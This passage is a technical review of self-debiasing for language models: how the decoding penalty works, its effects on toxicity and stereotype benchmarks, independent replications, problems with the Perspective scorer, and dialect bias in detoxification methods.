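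With λ at 10, a token reaches that minimum only if the description raises its probability by at least 0.46, which is rare. With λ at 100, the highest setting, a rise of 0.046 is enough, so the method comes close to dividing the probability of any noticeably affected token by 100. In the example, "moron" would drop to 0.004.

To avoid several attributes at once, the program runs the model once for each description and uses the smallest difference. If the probability of "moron" falls from 0.3 to 0.2 after a description of threats but rises to 0.5 after a description of rudeness, the differences are 0.1 and −0.2, and the program uses −0.2. With an average, the first difference would cancel half of the second. However, a harmless word loses probability if even one description happens to make it more likely, and each added description increases that risk.

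### Why the prompt announces harmful text

Schick and colleagues gave several reasons for describing the harm and avoiding the words that this makes likelier, instead of using the simpler method of putting "The following text does not contain a threat:" in front of the text and letting the model write. Language models of the time handled negation badly, so they might have treated that sentence much like its opposite. Describing the harm also makes it easy to combine several attributes, as described above.

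Their main argument was that the direct prompt would have side effects. Someone who reads "The following text is not racist:" will expect a text that has something to do with racism, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention it, and would find "The sun is shining" a strange continuation. A language model has learned from text written by people who share this expectation, so the direct prompt would make it more likely to write about racism and change the probability of nearly every word. Self-debiasing leaves the relative probabilities of all unpenalised words unchanged.

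This benefit depends on the rule working in only one direction. *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (2023) describes a two-sided version, which also raises tokens that are likelier in the plain run. In the example above, applying the same exponential in both directions would raise "genius" to 0.94 and lower "pilot" from 0.20 to 0.05, even though the description had no effect on "pilot". A two-sided rule helps bring out differences between two prompts, but it disturbs the model's ordinary writing much more.

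### Problems with subtracting probabilities

The penalty depends on how many percentage points a token's probability gains, which is a poor measure of how harmful the token is. Suppose the description raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.02. By Bayes' rule, this 20-fold increase is strong evidence that the word belongs to the unwanted kind of text. But the difference is only −0.019, so with λ at 10 the multiplier is about 0.83 and the slur keeps most of its probability. "Moron" became only 1.7 times more likely in the earlier example, yet its multiplier was 0.135.

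A single rare offensive word does little harm because the model seldom picks it, but there are often many such words. For example, 20 insults that each rise from 0.005 to 0.02 have a combined plain probability of 0.1, and self-debiasing with λ at 10 lowers this only to about 0.087. If a single insult rose from 0.1 to 0.4, self-debiasing would lower its probability to about 0.006. Raising λ to 100 helps with the rare words, since the multiplier for the slur falls to 0.15, but it also suppresses common, harmless words more strongly. A description of threats might raise "I" from 0.2 to 0.3 because people usually make threats in the first person. With λ at 100, "I" would then get the minimum multiplier of 0.01.

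Subtraction also fails when the model is already almost certain of a harmful word. If a token has a probability of 0.95 without the description, adding the description can raise it by at most 0.05, so the largest possible penalty at λ = 10 only lowers it to 0.92. This probably explains one of the failures that Schick and colleagues printed. Their prompt broke off in the middle of a quoted death threat, and GPT2-XL repeated "I'm going to kill you" until it reached the length limit. With self-debiasing at λ = 10, it produced exactly the same text.

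Later methods subtract log-probabilities instead, so that the penalty depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

### Results with GPT2-XL

Schick and colleagues tested the method on the 1,225 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT2-XL continued each prompt with 20 tokens, using beam search with three partial texts at a time. They applied the descriptions of all six Perspective attributes at once and mainly measured the percentage of continuations that had an attribute according to Perspective. These percentages cover one continuation per prompt, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures for the worst of 25 samples.

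For comparison, they also tried two older techniques. One was a filter that blocked 403 words. The other was further pretraining of GPT2-XL for three rounds on 10,000 web documents that Perspective rated as unlikely to have any of the six attributes.

| Method | Toxicity | Threat | Average of six attributes | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 61.1% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
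| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 8.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | 15.4% | 27.2% | – |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 11.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Further pretraining | 51.5% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
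| Further pretraining and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 10.1% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

At the highest setting, λ = 100, self-debiasing cut the average rate by more than half, though almost three in ten continuations still counted as toxic. All six attributes fell by more than half, but profanity (53.5% to 24.6%) and sexually explicit language (36.1% to 17.8%) fell by a slightly smaller proportion than threats and identity attacks. Going from no steering to λ = 10 lowered the average by 10.6 points and raised perplexity by only 0.1, while going from 50 to 100 lowered the average by 3.2 points and raised perplexity by 2.2.

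The word filter did slightly better on average than self-debiasing with λ = 10. But it hardly reduced threats, because a threat need not contain a swear word. It also blocks its 403 words even in contexts where they are harmless. Combining the two methods brought the average down to 22.2%, so they evidently catch different things.

#### Full descriptions and keywords

Schick and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with eight keywords, including "rude", "sexist", "violent" and "threat", which they put in parentheses before the text. They suspected that a pretrained model might understand single words more easily than definitions. But with λ at 100, keywords gave an average rate of 22.3% and a perplexity of 19.5, both worse than the full descriptions gave with λ at 50. They concluded that language models can make good use of descriptions that go beyond keywords.

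At roughly equal perplexity, though, the full descriptions did only 1.5 points better than the keywords, which did not cover quite the same attributes. Keywords without definitions achieved most of the reduction from 39.4%.

#### A weak version of further pretraining

Further pretraining performed worst in the table, but Schick and colleagues used far less data for it than others had. Gehman and colleagues continued training on about 150,000 documents and found this to be one of the most effective methods they tried.

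Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, compared the two approaches on the same 1,225 prompts using the smallest GPT-2. Self-debiasing lowered the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 31.7%, while further pretraining on 722 megabytes of text with very low toxicity scores lowered it to 11.2%. Training was much more effective in this setting, with a small model and plenty of clean text. The case for self-debiasing is strongest when no such text is available or when changing the model's parameters is impractical.

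#### The cost in fluency

The perplexities in the table are for Wikipedia articles, not for the text that the steered model generates. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) used GPT2-XL to score the text that GPT2-Large generated from the challenging prompts. Perplexity was 6.9 without steering and between 14.3 and 23.5 with self-debiasing, for λ between 10 and 100. Steering thus at least doubled the perplexity of generated text, whereas the lowest setting had almost no effect on Wikitext-2. This difference is as expected, because encyclopedia prose contains few words that the method would penalise.

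Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean worse writing, because repetitive text, like the repeated death threat, has very low perplexity. To find out whether readers would notice any decline in quality, Schick and colleagues had to ask people.

### Human ratings

GPT2-XL continued 100 randomly chosen challenging prompts, both without self-debiasing and with it at λ = 100. Three crowdworkers in the United States then judged every continuation. They answered the same questions about the six attributes that were used in self-diagnosis, plus one question about fluency and one about coherence.

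| Measure | Unsteered | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six attributes, human raters | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Average of six attributes, Perspective | 43.8% | 19.7% |
| Toxicity, human raters | 39.0% | 19.7% |
| Toxicity, Perspective | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Fluent, human raters | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Coherent, human raters | 86.3% | 91.0% |

In the unsteered text, Perspective found the attributes nearly twice as often as people did. But both recorded a drop of about half with self-debiasing, which is good evidence that the method did more than exploit quirks of Perspective. The absolute rates in the main experiment, however, are probably too high. In one printed example, an obvious false alarm, self-debiasing replaced a crude sexual remark with "he's a big shot", and Perspective's estimate of the probability of a threat rose from 24.5% to 76.2%.

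People also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent and coherent, despite its higher perplexity. With only 100 prompts, the improvement may be due to chance, but the ratings showed no sign of the loss of quality that the higher perplexity might suggest. The raters agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.42. Their disagreements about fluency and coherence often involved repeated phrases, wrong punctuation and prompts that were not normal English, such as excerpts from chat logs.

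### Stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs

Perspective has no attribute for gender bias or most other social biases, so Schick and colleagues needed a different test for these. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had asked crowdworkers to write 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence in each pair is more stereotypical. For example, "Fat people can never really be attractive" is paired with the same sentence about thin people.

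The test is for masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The program hides the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the correct words. In the example, it checks whether "never" and "attractive" are more predictable in a sentence about fat people or in one about thin people. The words that name the groups stay visible and don't count towards the total, because otherwise a sentence could get a higher total just for naming a group that appears more often in the training data. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher total. A model without these stereotypes would score 50%.

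For self-debiasing, Schick and colleagues preceded each sentence with a line stating that the following text discriminates against people because of their age, religion or whichever category the pair belonged to. If this makes "never" much more likely in the sentence about fat people but not in the one about thin people, the first sentence loses more of its score. They treated each category separately and set λ to 50. They tested BERT with 110 million and 336 million parameters, and RoBERTa-large with 355 million. Each cell in the table below shows the score before and after self-debiasing, and the numbers in parentheses are counts of pairs.

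| Category | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour (516) | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Gender (262) | 58.0 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 54.2 | 58.4 → 54.2 |
| Occupation or social status (172) | 59.9 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 51.2 | 66.9 → 64.5 |
| Nationality (159) | 62.9 → 53.5 | 52.2 → 50.1 | 66.7 → 66.0 |
| Religion (105) | 71.4 → 66.7 | 68.6 → 66.7 | 74.3 → 67.7 |
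| Age (87) | 55.2 → 48.3 | 55.2 → 57.5 | 71.3 → 64.4 |
| Sexual orientation (84) | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |
| Physical appearance (63) | 63.5 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 61.9 | 73.0 → 58.7 |
| Disability (60) | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| All pairs (1,508) | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |

Overall, all three models moved towards 50%, but none reached it. RoBERTa started with the highest score and improved the most. Its training data included web pages that people had shared on Reddit, which Nangia and colleagues thought likely to contain more stereotypes than the Wikipedia articles and books used for BERT.

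Occupation, disability and sexual orientation got worse for BERT-base, as did age and sexual orientation for BERT-large. Most of these changes are tiny. The increase comes from one pair out of 172 for occupation, two pairs for age and three for disability. Changes this small are weak evidence of a real effect, and so are the equally small improvements elsewhere in the table.

The result for sexual orientation is harder to dismiss, because the score rose for all three models, and for BERT-base by about eight pairs out of 84. Schick and colleagues suggested that their prompt did not suit the pairs. In one pair, the stereotypical sentence is "You can't trust gay guys at all". The other sentence changes only the group, so it also discriminates against people because of their sexual orientation. The prompt can then raise the probability of the same words in both sentences, so the penalty no longer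 falls mainly on the stereotype. This explanation is plausible, but it would also apply to many pairs in other categories, and those mostly improved.

The score also counts only which sentence the model prefers, not by how much. A method can therefore improve the score a lot by reversing many slight preferences while leaving the strongest stereotypes in place.

### Whether the model has to recognise the attribute

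Schick and colleagues presented self-diagnosis and self-debiasing together, but self-debiasing does not require the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text is toxic. It only requires that the description shift the model's word choice in roughly the right direction. A model could do this well and still be bad at answering questions, or the reverse, so high accuracy at self-diagnosis does not by itself explain why self-debiasing works.

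The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance in self-diagnosis, but in the experiment by Park and Rudzicz, self-debiasing still reduced its share of toxic continuations by 19% in relative terms. The rates for the other attributes fell as well. This suggests that steering doesn't depend on the model giving correct answers in self-diagnosis. The reduction was much smaller than the 52% for GPT2-XL at λ = 100, so a larger model seems to help, although the two experiments were separate and the smaller model was less toxic to begin with.

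Park and Rudzicz also tried training a model instead of prompting it with a description. They trained a second copy of the small GPT-2 further on toxic web documents and used its probabilities in place of those from the prompted run, with the same exponential penalty. The share of toxic continuations fell to 29.5% when they trained on the most toxic 5% of documents and to 32.0% with the most toxic 2%, compared with 31.7% using the description. A single line of text for each attribute was about as useful as a model trained on hundreds of megabytes of toxic writing, at least for this small model and this form of penalty.

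None of this shows that the effect depends on what the description means. Any unusual line in front of a text will change the next-token distribution somewhat, and the method penalises whichever tokens become likelier. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (2023) tested whether the meaning matters by reversing the descriptions.

### Limitations and computing cost

Schick and colleagues found that their method was often too aggressive and penalised harmless words. They also pointed out that it evaluates each word using only the text before it. A word can look like the start of an insult and turn out to be innocent once the sentence is complete, but by then the program has already selected or avoided the word. Beam search helps a little, because it can still drop a partial text that turns out badly.

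The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, and some forms of bias may be hard to describe in a way that a language model responds to properly. The wording also raises a political question, because most of the descriptions came from Perspective, and so from a technology company. Schick and colleagues wanted them written instead by fact-checkers, anti-hate groups and others who know how abuse works in a particular place. They had the same worry about their human ratings, since untrained crowdworkers judge by their own perceptions and may not know the communities that a text attacks.

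The experiments covered only English and a handful of models, and relied heavily on Perspective, which can miss subtle bias and react too strongly to individual words. The percentages are also hard to reproduce exactly because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw updated Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions.

The method needs no training, but it requires more computation for every token because each description needs its own run of the model. With the six descriptions in the main experiment, the model processes seven versions of the text for each new token, which takes about seven times as much computation. Running them in parallel saves time if the hardware has spare capacity, but it doesn't reduce the total. The descriptions also take up space in the prompt. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, so for the perplexity tests Schick and colleagues shortened the text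 to 992 tokens to leave room for the descriptions.

Because the method only makes harmful text less likely, "Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing" warned against using it as the sole safeguard in a real application. The paper also noted an advantage of letting users choose the descriptions. Someone writing crime fiction, for example, could leave out the one for violent language and keep the others.

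## Independent tests of self-debiasing and of its measurements (2021 to 2026)

Most of the evidence for self-debiasing so far comes from Schick and colleagues, who designed it. Other researchers have since compared it with rival methods and tried it with descriptions that should not work. Researchers have also studied the measurements, especially the Perspective scores behind most of the results.

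### Comparison with four other methods

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared self-debiasing with four methods that change the model itself. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text in which a program has swapped words such as "he" and "she". The dropout method also trains the model further, but switches off more of the network at random, which may keep the model from learning stereotyped associations. SentenceDebias and INLP look for the part of the model's internal representations that encodes an attribute such as gender and remove it.

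They tested GPT-2 and three masked language models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) for gender, racial and religious bias. Their tests included CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. StereoSet gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is [MASK]", and three words to fill it. One word fits a stereotype ("Mexican"), one goes against it ("American") and one makes no sense ("computer"). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotypical word to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is ideal, as in CrowS-Pairs.

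The table shows the scores before and after self-debiasing for the smallest GPT-2 and the base version of BERT:

| Bias and model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 60.28 → 59.34 | 57.25 → 52.29 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 62.65 → 60.84 | 56.87 → 56.11 |
| Race, BERT | 57.03 → 54.30 | 62.33 → 56.70 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 58.90 → 57.33 | 59.69 → 53.29 |
| Religion, BERT | 59.70 → 57.26 | 62.86 → 56.19 |
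| Religion, GPT-2 | 63.26 → 60.45 | 62.86 → 58.10 |

Self-debiasing improved all 12 scores, as well as five of the six StereoSet scores for ALBERT and RoBERTa. None of the other four methods was as consistent, and Meade and colleagues concluded that self-debiasing was the strongest.

But the improvements on StereoSet were small. For gender, self-debiasing closed only 9% of the gap between BERT's score and 50%, and 14% of the gap for GPT-2. Other methods sometimes did much better on a single test. SentenceDebias, for example, lowered GPT-2's gender score to 56.05, but it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikitext-2 from 30.2 to 65.5, whereas self-debiasing raised it only to 31.9.

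The drops on CrowS-Pairs look larger, but that test has few examples. GPT-2's improvement for gender comes from two pairs out of 262, and BERT's for religion from seven out of 105. Meade and colleagues also changed the scoring. Nangia and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the words that two sentences share, while Meade and colleagues compared those of the words that differ, such as "trailers" and "mansions". This change makes the scores more sensitive to how common each group's name is, and they are not comparable with those Schick and colleagues reported.

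A model can also improve its stereotype score by getting worse at language, because one that chose words at random would score a perfect 50%. StereoSet therefore records how often the model prefers a meaningful word to the meaningless one. With self-debiasing for gender, this figure hardly changed for BERT, but for GPT-2 it fell from 91.0% to 89.1%. Choosing at random in about 5% of cases would produce a fall of that size and lower GPT-2's gender score by about 0.6 points. By this rough estimate, a third of the 1.8-point improvement could come from the model getting worse at language.

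#### Why one test did not apply

Meade and colleagues also used SEAT, which tests a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each sentence. For example, SEAT measures whether the representations of sentences with female words are closer to those of sentences about family than to those of sentences about work, and whether the reverse is true for male words.

Self-debiasing can't change the result of such a test because it adjusts only the model's output probabilities. The model's parameters stay the same, and so does its representation of a given sentence. Self-debiasing therefore has no effect on a classifier built on those representations either. The learned associations remain in the model, and self-debiasing only makes them less visible in the text the model generates.

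It is hard to say how much this matters in practice because SEAT has its own problems. It found no statistically significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, even though the other two tests showed a preference for stereotypes.

### Reversed, random and blank descriptions

If self-debiasing depends on what the description means, a different description should give a different result. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami tested this in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, using GPT-2 Large and 1,200 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

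The researchers first ran self-debiasing with the six original descriptions. Then they replaced the key words with antonyms, mostly from a thesaurus, so that the line added to the prompt became, for example, "The following text contains polite, respectful, or reasonable language:". They replaced "a threat" with "help". Since self-debiasing penalises the words that a description makes more likely, these descriptions should have made the output ruder.

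For the third version, they replaced the description with random letters, as in "The following text contains raoh iwie lind alhi okfhhsdf:", and averaged the results over five sets of these strings. The fourth version was a single space, which apparently replaced the entire extra line, because they explain that an empty string would have left the output unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of continuations that have an attribute according to Perspective, averaged over the six attributes. As before, λ is the strength of the penalty.

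| Description | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Opposite | 18.7% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 20.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| Blank | 22.7% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Without self-debiasing, the figure was 22.2%. The original descriptions worked best at every strength, but at λ = 100 all the other descriptions also reduced the attributes, including those that should have increased them.

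#### How much the meaning contributes

At λ = 100, the original descriptions lowered the average by 12.5 points and random letters lowered it by 6.4. The meaning of the descriptions can therefore account for at most 6.1 points, or about half of the drop. The opposite descriptions lowered the average by 9.2 points, so only 3.3 points, or about a quarter of the drop, depend on whether the descriptions are of harmful or harmless text.

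The meaning of the descriptions matters more when the penalty is weaker. At λ = 10, the original descriptions lowered the average by 6.0 points and random letters lowered it by 1.3, so meaning can account for nearly 80% of the drop. The difference between harmful and harmless descriptions accounts for about 40%.

These shares are rough because they assume that the effects add up. A strong penalty may suppress the same offensive word for two reasons, and subtraction then counts the whole effect as due to the random letters. But the differences between the versions are probably real. At λ = 100, for example, 24.4% of continuations were toxic with the original descriptions and 31.7% with the opposite ones, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with 1,200 prompts.

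Morabito and colleagues judged the method by pass-or-fail tests. It failed the test with opposite descriptions but passed the one with random and blank descriptions, because these reduced harmful text less than the originals did. The pass doesn't show how much of the reduction remained even when the description was gibberish. That remaining reduction also limits what can be concluded from the human ratings that Schick and colleagues collected for text generated at λ = 100. The ratings are good evidence that harmful text became rarer, but not that the descriptions were the reason.

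Morabito and colleagues repeated the tests on 1,200 randomly chosen prompts. Only about seven of the unsteered continuations were toxic, too few to support a conclusion. Their text and summary table also contradict each other on whether self-debiasing passed this part.

#### Why gibberish might reduce toxicity

One possible explanation is that any extra line disturbs the probabilities, and the penalty then falls mainly on the likeliest words. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.5 and a line of random letters raises it to 0.55. At λ = 100, this increase is enough to trigger the minimum multiplier of 0.01, and after rescaling, the insult's probability is about 0.01. Rare words lose less because the penalty depends on how many percentage points a word gains.

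On most prompts, this would just make the text less predictable. But the challenging prompts are in the dataset because language models tend to continue them with toxic text. The most likely next word is often offensive, so almost anything that pushes the model towards the second or third most likely word will lower the toxicity score.

This explanation fits the table. At λ = 10, the same disturbance would lower the insult's probability only from 0.5 to 0.38, and random letters had little effect at that strength. The explanation would also account for the blank having less effect than random letters. The program uses the largest rise that any of the six descriptions causes, so six different strings give six chances of penalising a likely word, while six identical spaces give only one. Penalising likely words at random by similar amounts would test the explanation directly, but Morabito and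 colleagues did not try this.

The opposite descriptions probably also worked because a line about polite language can make insults more likely, and self-debiasing then penalises those insults. Schick and colleagues had argued that mentioning a subject makes a model write about it, even if the sentence denies it. Morabito and colleagues found something similar when they put an instruction beginning "Be positive, polite, respectful" before the prompts and let GPT-2 write without any penalty. The average rose from 22.2% to 27.3%, compared with 23.3% when random letters replaced the instruction. Some of the increase may have come from GPT-2 repeating the prompts, which were often already toxic.

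A better model, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, responded to such instructions as expected. The polite instruction lowered the average from 11.9% to 7.2%, and an instruction to be rude and threatening raised it to 32.6%. The failure with opposite descriptions may therefore come from GPT-2's poor grasp of the words rather than from the self-debiasing method. Morabito and colleagues could not run self-debiasing on text-davinci-003 because OpenAI did not provide access to its full next-token distributions.

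### Changes in the Perspective scores

While Morabito and colleagues were working, an update to Perspective changed their results. They ran self-debiasing at λ = 10 with the same prompts and descriptions before and after the update, and the average over six attributes fell from 28.6% to 16.2%. This difference is about as large as the effect of self-debiasing at λ = 100. Toxicity barely changed (39.5% to 39.4%), but severe toxicity fell from 36.5% to 5.1% and threats from 11.5% to 3.5%.

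The main score was not always stable either. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 since 2020. Of the 25,000 sentences originally in the most toxic band, with scores of at least 0.75, only about 5,000 still scored that high.

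Such changes can also reorder a ranking. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to score text from 37 language models as each was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of the same text at once, 24 models changed position, although the benchmark was only about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

The same problem affects research on steering. Researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers and compare them with new scores for their own method, which favours the new method if Perspective has become more lenient. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method originally compared with figures from the DExperts paper. UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores also improved, and UDDIA compared less favourably with them than before.

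Comparisons within one experiment are safer, provided that the researchers score everything at about the same time, so the differences between the four kinds of description are more informative than the absolute rates. It is also risky to compare the 22.2% for unsteered GPT-2 Large with the 39.4% that Schick and colleagues reported for GPT2-XL, because both the models and the versions of Perspective differ.

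#### The end of the service

In early December 2026, Perspective is still running for existing users. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February, will close the service at the end of the month, and is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Once it closes, researchers will be unable to repeat the published tests of self-debiasing with the original scorer.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on existing text, but not to score the output of a new method.

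Hartmann and colleagues found no adequate replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for its public competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service could change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have public parameters and take a definition of harmful content from a prompt, which makes them more adaptable. But their results depend on who writes the prompt, and researchers rarely keep track of prompt versions. The evaluation also risks being circular if one prompted model steers the text and a similar one grades it, since both may make the same mistakes.

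### Classifier errors in detoxified text

A classifier would become less useful as the text it scored became less toxic, even if the classifier itself never changed. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They removed toxic documents from its training data, discarded toxic drafts with a separate classifier, and steered it with PPLM. When they combined the methods, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

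Human raters agreed that the text had improved, and their average ratings ranked the methods roughly as Perspective did. But for the most heavily detoxified models, raters often disagreed with Perspective's high scores. This is expected, because as toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts Perspective flags. Beyond a certain point, a lower Perspective score may mean only that the model has learned to avoid Perspective's errors.

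Welbl and colleagues also found that the standard test, which stops each continuation after 20 tokens, can cut a harmless word short and leave "ass" at the end. Twenty tokens may also be too few to judge what a text means, and longer continuations brought the human and automatic ratings closer together. Schick and colleagues used the same limit.

Many of Perspective's errors affect particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues describe Jigsaw's own early evaluation, in which "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. They also cite a test in which an insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 study of a widely used toxicity scorer, which rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A method can therefore improve its score by avoiding words that certain groups use, even when those words are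 harmless.

### Harm to minority dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxified models avoid such words. They applied four methods to a mid-sized GPT-2: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and keeping the least toxic of ten generated continuations. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in the English white Americans typically use.

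Perplexity rose on both versions, but much more on the African American English one, and the gap grew with the strength of the steering. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the other version. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Steering also raised perplexity more on tweets that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with 2.1 on ordinary tweets.

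Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. They rated the detoxified models worse on African American English in fluency, style and especially relevance, and the models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blamed the labelled data that all four methods used. Annotators who did not know the dialect had often marked it as toxic, and many toxic comments contained words for minorities because they attacked those groups. Welbl and colleagues tested partly different methods and found similar harm, including a loss of positive text about marginalised groups.

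Neither group tested self-debiasing. It needs no labelled data, but Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based methods to have the same problem. For example, a description of swearing might raise the probability of "ain't" from 0.05 to 0.10 because swearing and "ain't" are both common in informal writing. With λ at 100, self-debiasing would then almost eliminate "ain't". Measuring perplexity on the paired tweets with and without self-debiasing would show whether this happens.

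More recent research suggests that bias against African American English persists. Ghimire found that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, gave African American English scores for "identity hate" that were on average 8.8 times as high as those for standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found bias in reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use to score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in the dialect than for those in mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. When people wrote in the dialect, the models also favoured replies in mainstream English.

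Instruction-tuned models have a similar preference without any steering. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models tended to continue text in standard English even when all the preceding text was in African American English, particularly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". This bias is at least partly correctable. Steering the models' internal states towards the dialect improved the match about twice as much as the best of the other methods tried, which included prompting.

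### Re-running other steering methods

Measurement problems also affect attributes other than toxicity. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems with the same prompts and the same scoring. They started from 110 papers that proposed a method and kept only systems with public code that control sentiment, topic or keywords. They added four well-known systems, including two prompted chat models. The study included neither self-debiasing nor tests of toxicity, so its results are not direct evidence about either.

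The original papers typically used a single classifier to decide whether a text had the intended sentiment or topic, while Lorandi and Belz averaged the results of three. The choice of classifier can make a large difference. GeDi's sentiment control was 97.6% accurate when measured with one classifier and 81.0% with another.

They could compare eight of their results, from six systems, with the original figures. Five were lower and three were higher. DExperts changed the most, falling from 95.4% to 50.5% on sentiment, no better than chance. BOLT, which adjusts token probabilities separately for each text, fell from 80.1% to 64.9%, while PPLM rose from 78.8% to 82.2%. The correlation between the old and new figures was 0.31, which was not statistically significant with so few results.

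The DExperts score of almost exactly 50% could also be due to a set-up error that left the steering with no effect. The result is therefore good evidence that published figures can be hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that the method does not work.

Simple prompting worked well for controlling sentiment but not topic. Given only an instruction, Llama 2 70B, a chat model from 2023, produced the requested sentiment 90.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the best specialised system. It produced the requested topic only 55.6% of the time, compared with 84.3%. Adding two examples to the prompt made the model worse at both tasks.

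Lorandi and Belz also tested perplexity as a measure of fluency by comparing it with SLOR. SLOR subtracts the log-probability each word would have on its own, so that a text does not score badly just for containing rare words. For the specialised sentiment systems, the two measures agreed almost perfectly. When the chat models were included, the correlation almost disappeared, because some chat models had extremely high perplexities but ordinary SLOR scores. Lorandi and Belz did not ask people to read the texts, so it remains unclear which measure was closer to a reader's judgement.

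## Letting the model judge its own drafts while it writes (2022 onwards)

Unlike self-debiasing, some methods ask the model whether a text is harmful and use the answer to decide which text to keep. The model writes all or part of a draft, then judges it by answering a yes/no or similar question. Depending on the answer, a program lets the model continue or makes it try again.

### Discarding bad drafts

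The simplest form is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several complete texts and the program discards those that self-diagnosis flags. Schick and colleagues considered this before turning to self-debiasing, but dismissed it as too inefficient. To get one acceptable text, the model has to write two drafts on average if half are acceptable, but 100 if only 1 in 100 is.

The model's mistakes in judging drafts also matter more when acceptable drafts are rare, just as a classifier's mistakes matter more when the hateful tweets it looks for are rare. If 1% of drafts are acceptable and self-diagnosis correctly classifies 90% of the acceptable drafts and 90% of the unacceptable ones, only about 8% of the drafts that pass are acceptable.

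Long texts make the problem worse, because one bad sentence spoils the whole draft. If each sentence has an 80% chance of being acceptable, a ten-sentence text has only an 11% chance. The model would have to write about nine drafts, or 93 sentences, on average to get an acceptable one. If it checked each sentence before writing the next, it would replace only the bad ones and write 12.5 sentences on average. However, it would then have to judge unfinished text, which may look harmless until the next sentence is added.

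### CognacGen

In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used a model's judgements to enforce rules that depend on factual knowledge. Each task in their benchmark, COGNAC, gives the model a topic, three example sentences and something to avoid. For instance, it has to continue a list of British citizens without mentioning any politicians. A program checks the output against WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, or Wikidata, which contains facts about people.

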